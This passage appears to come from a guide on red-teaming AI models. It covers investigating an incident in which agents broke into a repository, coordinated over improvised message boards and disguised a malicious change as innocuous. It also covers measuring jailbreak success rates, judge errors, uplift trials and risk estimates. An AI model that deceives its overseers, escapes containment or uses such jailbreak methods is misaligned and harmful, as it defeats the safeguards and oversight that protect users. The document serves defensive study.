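An incident report's explanation of what caused the incident is a hypothesis that a red team can test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the repository and then to each other. This explanation fits the transcripts but needs to be tested experimentally. A team could compare runs of the scenario with impossible and solvable tasks, then runs with and without the shared repository. If agents with solvable tasks attack the imitation company just as often, the benchmark's impossible tasks were not the main cause.

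Nobody can easily run that experiment on the internal research model that about 95% of the attacking agents used. OpenAI did not intend to release this model, and deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the benchmark. A team could try the scenario on Sol, but good behavior from Sol would be weak evidence about how the internal model would behave.

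The choice of cases also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample contains mostly attackers, so they could not learn from it how many agents knew about the attack and stayed out. On a later visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the message board. They then expanded and revised their report considerably. The email company would make the same mistake if it collected only cases in which a document had leaked. It also needs cases in which the assistant received a similar request and refused.

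There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. Those agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as innocuous, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A company that uses a model to sort thousands of complaints should expect similar errors and should have people read a random sample from every group.

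OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a scenario writer would want to know. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

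### Preparing for the last failure

The attack followed an earlier incident that OpenAI thought it had dealt with. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the same repository, which they were already using to leave each other messages. On 4 July, their heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI worked on the weakness that had given them administrator access and, on 6 July, switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. A day later, agents were communicating again by a different method.

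A red team that had turned the June incident into one exact scenario could have tested the repair, found that it worked, and approved the restart. But the agents could communicate without administrator access wherever one could write and another could read, and the repository had several such places. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

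It is therefore better to write several scenarios for each incident, keeping the suspected cause but changing how the request reaches the assistant. In the price-list case, the request might arrive in a calendar invitation, a shared document or a voicemail transcript. The company should use some of these scenarios while it repairs the assistant and save the rest to test the repair. If the assistant passes only the scenarios the developers had seen, they have not fixed the underlying flaw.

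Incidents at other companies can show which causes are common across developers. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so a developer whose own agents have never done this still has reason to test for it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We can't tell from this count how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were, but 44 cases are enough to start sorting by cause. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the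 models involved, which would let them check whether a scenario reproduces the failure.

Outsiders' findings help only if they reach the people who write the tests. In October 2024, in an exercise connected to ARIA, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. A year after the exercise, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* discussed its design and results. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as the independent one, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

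Even cooperative investigations take time. The independent report appeared 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began, which was quick for an event of that size. NIST published its plan for the ARIA pilot in May 2024 and the results 18 months later, in November 2025. A developer may replace a model several times in that period. A company can't wait that long to protect its users, so it should write a rough scenario from its own logs within days and correct it once the full explanation is available.

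None of this helps with harms that nobody notices. If the email assistant quietly favours one supplier in the replies it drafts, no user will complain, and the logs will contain only polite and competent emails. The company can look for such problems by choosing 1,000 drafts at random and asking people with no stake in the product to check them. The reviewers would need to compare drafts across many users, because the bias would not be visible in a single draft.

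## Judging whether an attack succeeded

Suppose two red teams try the same 100 attacks on the email assistant, and each attack has a 2% chance of working on each try. The first team tries each attack once and reports a success rate of about 2%. The second team tries each attack 50 times, counts it as successful if it ever works, and reports about 64%. Both teams are honest and tested the same assistant, but a manager who saw only the two percentages would probably think the assistant had become far more dangerous between the tests.

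In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this kind of problem. They draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use to turn vague concepts, such as the health of an economy, into numbers. They point out that nobody would accept that a new medical treatment was better if researchers had compared two-year survival under it with three-year survival under the old one.

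The team has to decide what its success rate should estimate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, this depends on the threat model, which should specify an exact criterion for success, the goals attackers might have, how common each goal is, and the conditions of an attack, such as what attackers know and can change. The team also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

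The team can't observe the true rate directly, so it tests a sample of goals and relies on a judge, either a person or a program, to apply the criterion. Equally safe systems can therefore get different rates if the teams testing them allowed different numbers of attempts, chose poor goals or used a judge that made mistakes. A criterion can also be exact but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

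### One attempt or 392

Most published rates are the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *K* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one succeeds is 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392.

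A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established method called GCG. Generation Exploitation repeats a request under 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Its developers collected eight responses under each setting, or 392 per goal, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. They collected only one response per goal for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

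Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these figures cannot show which method is better. They suggest allowing GCG 392 responses too, using the strings it tried during its search. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so neither rate indicates how today's models would perform, but researchers could make the same mistake with any model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of 17 jailbreaks. Its researchers had allowed about 50 attempts per goal for the jailbreaks but only one for the plain requests that served as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges,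 so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker may have been able to do nearly as well as the best jailbreak just by repeating plain requests.

Repetition can matter at ordinary settings too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. None succeeded on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, a language model judged that at least one attempt had succeeded for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers also read the responses and informally estimated the figure at about 42%.

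The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One attack wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other keeps rewording it. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could produce up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack could produce only one. When both could produce up to five, the story attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. However, the second test also let rewording start only one separate search instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

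Even an accurate success rate for single attempts is not enough to predict the success rate after many. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks always work on one assistant and the other 80 never do. On a second assistant, every attack works 20% of the time. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 20%. After 49 attempts per attack, still only 20% of the attacks have worked at least once on the first assistant, compared with almost 100% on the second.

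Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. Its single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, but its success rate over 49 attempts rose as they increased the randomness. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but some that had practically never succeeded now occasionally did.

A red team should therefore repeat each attack and record how often it succeeds. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each. Many almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. Trying each attack only once would have missed some of the reliable ones and made some that rarely work look reliable. If two attacks on the email assistant would do equal damage, the company should repair the flaw behind the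 one that worked 40 times out of 50 before the flaw behind the one that worked once.

The right number of attempts to test depends on the attacker. Anyone can send the email assistant 50 hostile messages, so for prompt injection the 64% success rate over 50 attempts is more informative than the 2% rate for a single attempt. A user who asks the assistant to write fraudulent emails may get only three attempts before the company suspends the account. At 2% per attempt, that user would succeed about 6% of the time. Since the team can rarely be sure how persistent attackers will be, it should report the success rate for several numbers of attempts.

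The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. A skilled red-teamer changes the attack after each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to work. Two attacks with the same number of attempts can also take different amounts of effort, because some automated attacks use other models to write and revise each message.

### Requests that were not harmful

A success rate is also misleading if the goals were harmless. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, researchers wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content or use that AI companies restrict. In some categories, including adult content, the requests succeeded without a jailbreak on 80–94% of first attempts with some models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' rules would forbid.

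They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would have clearly broken the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Yet the original study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

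Most of the requests were questions about whether the model could do something, such as create a set of campaign emails. A model that answers yes and asks for more details has hardly broken a rule. Chouldechova and colleagues also read the Llama 3 answers that the original researchers had published, and found that the model had refused the one clear violation. So attacks on a model can have a high success rate in this category even if the model refuses the only request it clearly should.

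Comparisons between categories are even harder to interpret. If a team writes mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about fraud, the model will seem weaker on adult content, whatever its real weaknesses are. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers have no established way to make requests in different categories equally difficult. The comparison would make sense if the team drew each category's requests from real use, as the email company could do with its logs, because the rates would then measure how often the product fails in practice.

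Before the attacks begin, someone who didn't write the goals should read each goal and ask whether the assistant would be doing anything wrong by carrying it out. This might take an afternoon for 100 goals. Borderline goals can stay in the test if the team reports them separately.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success, and a team needs to know how often each mistake happens. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes.

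If *a* is the true success rate for single attempts, real successes make up a share *a* of all responses, and the judge recognises TPR × *a* of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − *a*) of those. The expected attack success rate is therefore

ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. But the expected success rate based on the judge's decisions is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The following error rates produce this difference.

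| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of responses judged correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

In 100 responses from the first system, the judge recognises 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a total of 46. In 100 responses from the second, which also include 50 real successes, it recognises 45 and wrongly counts 15 failures, for a total of 60. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so a team that knew only its overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the difference came from the judge's errors.

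If the team knows both error rates, it can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second.

The correction is less reliable when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge flags 120 of the email assistant's 1,000 responses. The company's staff label a sample by hand and estimate a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The corrected rate is 8.2%, or about 82 real successes. But if the FPR is really 0.08, the corrected rate is only 4.9%, or about 49 successes. If the staff's estimate came from 100 failed attacks, 5 of which the judge wrongly flagged, they could not rule out an FPR of 0.08.

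Estimating the TPR is even harder, because a random sample contains few real successes. If the true rate is 8%, 200 responses will include only about 16. The staff could add harmful responses from a version of the assistant without safeguards, but the judge might recognise those more easily. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-model judges varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm. A judge that was accurate on ordinary harmful requests could be much less accurate on attacks.

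The team therefore needs separate error rates for each version of the assistant and each type of attack it wants to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one case in which judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another case, a judge that followed fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

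Repeated attempts make false positives much more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one success for 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attack works. After 392 attempts the figure would be 98%, the same as for a model on which 1% of attacks really succeed. Real errors probably cluster around certain requests, so the effect may be smaller, but a judge that seems accurate on single responses can still produce a meaningless success rate over many attempts.

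The simplest protection is for staff to read the responses the judge flagged for each goal until they find a real success or have read them all. This is much less work than reading every response, and it removes the false positives that matter most. It does not find successes the judge missed, so staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses.

### From a broken refusal to a useful answer

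Judges can also disagree because they define success differently. The simplest automated judge searches a response for common refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues used a phrase search, a trained classifier and a language-model judge to score the same attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages with relatively little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model.

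The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal but gave the attacker no help. However, the language model was not always the strictest judge. The science-fiction attack had a success rate of 37.3% according to the language model and zero according to the classifier. Nobody checked the language model's verdicts against careful human labels in this experiment, so its figures may be wrong too.

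Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already noticed this problem with translated requests. Other researchers had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the responses were vague or incoherent. The team built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests whose answers can be checked. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so publishing the responses would reveal nothing new.

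StrongREJECT scores each response with the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A language model sets "refused" to 1 if the response is a refusal and to 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the email assistant writes a fraudulent message that gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing. These become 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this message would fall just short. The red team should choose its threshold before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to change the threshold afterward.

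To check the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate responses and used the median rating for each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored responses an average of 0.484 too high, the StrongREJECT formula 0.012 too high, and OpenAI's content filter 0.161 too low.

The same benchmark shows how much an attacker gains from having many methods. The best of 37 jailbreaks had an average score of 0.74 against GPT-4o. When the researchers picked the most effective jailbreak for each request, the average rose to 0.95.

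A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few judges know enough about weapons or viruses to notice. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They used instructions or extra training to make models refuse harmless mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions. Then they used eight types of attack to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

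The researchers also wanted to test refusals that a developer had built into a model, so they reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to discuss. Because the rewording could have made the problems harder, they also wrote a harmless version of each problem, about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the harmless version.

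Nikolić and colleagues define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / normal accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls after an attack, where accuracy after the attack includes only responses in which the model gave an answer. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems, but only 45% of those it answers after an attack, the tax is 50%.

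Some attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, while others reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got past its refusals more than 99% of the time, but the attacks in that test reduced accuracy by up to 26%. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. A simple instruction to ignore the ban did not reduce accuracy, which shows that making the models refuse had not damaged their abilities.

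A red team should not assume that this loss of ability will protect the public. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

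Whether an output's usefulness matters depends on the harm. A fraudulent email is dangerous only if it might fool somebody, but a harassing message does harm as soon as the victim reads it. For prompt injection, the team may not need anyone to judge whether the attack succeeded, because it can run the assistant in a simulated mailbox and check the log to see whether a private file left the mailbox.

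### What to write down

Teams usually can't repair a bad comparison unless they kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies contained too little information. They also often found no explanation of how researchers had calculated their rates. Nguyen and colleagues propose a list of records that would let an outsider check a result. The table below adapts their list to a test of whether the email assistant leaks private files.

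| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The assistant sends a private file without its user's approval. |
| Goals | The full list of 100, with the reason each one counts as harmful. |
| System | The version of the assistant, its instructions, tools, filters and randomness setting. |
| Attacker | An outsider who can send email but cannot see the assistant's instructions. |
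| Attempts | 50 per goal, with every message and response saved, including the failures. |
| Effort | Hours of work by the testers and the number of calls to other models. |
| Baseline | The same 100 goals as plain requests, also with 50 attempts each. |
| Judge | The mailbox log, and a person who resolves unclear cases. |
| Judge's errors | True and false positive rates for each version and type of attack. |
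| Results | The number of goals achieved after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. |

The people who label responses should not know which version of the assistant wrote them, especially if they helped build one. If a program searches for attacks by trying to raise a judge's score, the team should use a different judge for the final count. Otherwise, the count may include responses that fool the judge without helping an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues could not avoid this problem completely, because the language model that judged their results had also helped produce two of the attacks.

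This record is worth keeping only if the team wants to compare rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming has a different purpose. It can provide an "existence proof" that a failure is possible, or uncover problems that nobody had thought of. If a tester finds that a calendar invitation can make the email assistant forward a contract, the company should repair the flaw whether the attack works 2% or 60% of the time. Repeating the attack 50 times would leave the tester less time to look for other flaws.

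Exploratory testers still need to agree on what counts as a failure, but they should be wary of turning their notes into a percentage, because the result would depend on how they spent their time. A tester who spends the afternoon trying variations of one weakness will record many successes, while one who keeps moving to new subjects may record very few. If the company wants a success rate for the calendar attack, the tester can keep exploring while a colleague runs the attack a fixed number of times on each version of the assistant.

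## Using trials with people to judge how serious a finding is

Suppose a red-teamer gets the email assistant to write a fraudulent invoice in 40 attempts out of 50, and a careful judge confirms that the invoices are convincing. The company now knows that the attack is reliable, but not whether a fraudster with the assistant would steal more than one without it. Templates for fake invoices may be easy to find, and writing the invoice may be the easiest part of the crime.

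To find out, the company could run an uplift trial with 200 volunteers who have no experience of fraud. It would randomly give half of them the assistant with its safeguards switched off and the other half a search engine. Everyone would have two hours to try to get a fake payment approved in a simulated office, where the staff have agreed to take part and don't know who has the assistant. If the volunteers chose their own group, the more skilful ones might prefer the assistant, and the company would mistake their skill for the assistant's help.

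If 20 people succeed with the search engine and 60 with the assistant, the finding is serious. If the numbers are 20 and 22, the assistant may add very little, but 200 people are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points, so the assistant could still be raising the success rate by more than half.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that members of a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Both make the groups more alike, which can hide a real effect.

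### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

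The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

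The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, AI probably didn't triple or quadruple novices' success on such a task, but the interval does not exclude a doubling, no effect, or a modest loss. The estimate also applies only to novices using mid-2025 models, with the laboratory and materials already provided. Trained biologists or novices with newer models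 could gain much more.

The detailed results showed signs of a benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

### Why the experts expected more

Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 had also suggested notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, although earlier studies of this kind sometimes included only 8 to 10 people.

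In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Developers hire virologists to red-team models in this subject, so the virologists' error is a reason to be cautious about severity ratings based only on expert opinion. The superforecasters, who have a record of good predictions but no special knowledge of virology, were the most accurate group, and even they expected 16% with AI.

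A trial on computers had a very different result with models of the same generation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written tasks. Still, the difference from the laboratory result is large enough to suggest that answering questions about biology and doing biology are separate skills.

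Novices also wasted some of the help available to them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The difficulty of teaching manual skill through a chatbot may explain fewer of the novices' failures than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials before doing any manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. Only 29 people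 used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Developers can correct bad advice much faster than novices can gain practical skill, so the laboratory result may not stay reassuring for long.

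### How trials change a red team's work

A red team should wait for trial results before giving a finding its final severity rating. The rating for the fraudulent invoices could start as an expert's provisional judgment and change once the company knows how much the assistant helps real people. It should not rise in direct proportion to the uplift, though, because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they treated a fivefold gain in skill as roughly a doubling of the risk.

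The red team also has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. An expert who reads a partly wrong answer can discard the errors and use the rest, while a novice may follow all of it. A red-teamer playing a novice should therefore ask the vague questions a novice would ask and follow the answers without silently correcting them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so a novice may now be able to carry out an attack that needed an expert in 2025. The team should test trained attackers separately, because a trial with novices gives little evidence of what they could do.

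Finally, trials show which practical steps people fail at. Suppose most volunteers in the fraud trial write a good invoice but fail when the accounts department replies with a question. The company would then learn very little from more examples of fraudulent invoices. The red team should find out whether the assistant can answer such questions, because its help would change the outcome there.

### Turning effort into risk

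Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, so their trial measures what people gain from a model once they are past its safeguards. Red-teaming can measure how much work it takes to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measurements in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

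In their scheme, red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they need to get each useful answer. The developer adds extra time whenever the real product would have banned the account. Threat experts then estimate how many people attempt the crime each year (*a*), how much damage a success does (*D*), and how long attackers persist before they give up. The yearly risk that the assistant adds is

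uplift = *a* × *D* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀),

where *P*₁ is the average chance of success with the guarded assistant and *P*₀ the average chance with no assistant. (In the paper, each is an integral over the time that different attackers are willing to spend.)

To find *P*₁, the developer starts from the unguarded assistant. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of evasion, which is the red team's measurement. The attacker ends up with the same answers but gets them later:

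*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 novices attempt a large invoice fraud each year, and each gives up after 40 days. Without the assistant, every day of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, for a total of 2%, or 20 successful frauds. With the unguarded assistant, each day adds 0.2 points, for a total of 8%, or 80 frauds.

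Without safeguards, an attacker makes two requests a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds half a day to each request, so the attacker needs 40 days to achieve what would otherwise take 20. The chance of success is then 4%, which means 40 frauds a year. The assistant, even with safeguards, accounts for 20 of them. If each fraud costs its victim $50,000, the assistant adds $1 million of damage a year. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

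| Change | Frauds without the assistant | Frauds with the guarded assistant | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | $1.0 million |
| Evasion takes a full day per request | 20 | 27 | $0.3 million |
| One jailbreak takes 10 days to find, then always works | 20 | 60 | $2.0 million |
| The unguarded assistant doubles the chance of success instead of quadrupling it | 20 | 20 | None |
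| Twice as many people attempt the fraud | 40 | 80 | $2.0 million |
| Each fraud costs $500,000 | 20 | 40 | $10.0 million |

The total is uncertain mainly because nobody knows the damage per fraud well, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of attempts is also poorly known. Neither the red team nor the trial can measure these inputs, so the company should be suspicious of any claim that the total is safely below a limit.

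However, both inputs cancel out when the company compares two sets of safeguards against the same attackers, so the result depends on the effort the red team measured and the uplift the trial measured. The third row also shows that an average evasion time can be misleading. A single jailbreak that takes ten days to find but works on every request is much more serious than having to spend half a day on each request, even though the first answer takes 20 times as long to get.

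Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that AI affects risk only by saving attackers time, so it leaves out anyone who attempts a fraud only because the assistant exists. They recommend continuing to red-team after release and recalculating the risk as people discover new attacks. In their simulated example, risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, which gives the developer time to respond. They acknowledge that the method suits harms that take weeks of work much better than harms that take a few requests, which probably include a single fraudulent email.

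### A large effect on persuasion

Trials of persuasion are evidence against the claim that AI is generally less dangerous than it looks, which people sometimes support by citing the laboratory result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

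The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

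AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. A red team testing for political manipulation should therefore count and check the claims in a conversation as well as judge its eloquence. It should also test any limit on message length, which might be a useful safeguard.

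The AI worked alone in these experiments, so they were not uplift trials. They show what a campaign could gain by replacing its human persuaders with AI. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people would give up a £1 bonus more readily than a month's salary.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on the opinions of people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. How much this matters depends on the harm, because a voter may have returned to their earlier opinion by election day, but someone who has paid a fraudulent invoice has already lost the money.

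### Results that arrive late

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in his post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four frontier models during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, but their first forecasts were poor and the models have changed a great deal.

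Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check what benchmark scores mean for real people. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model in between. He points out that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

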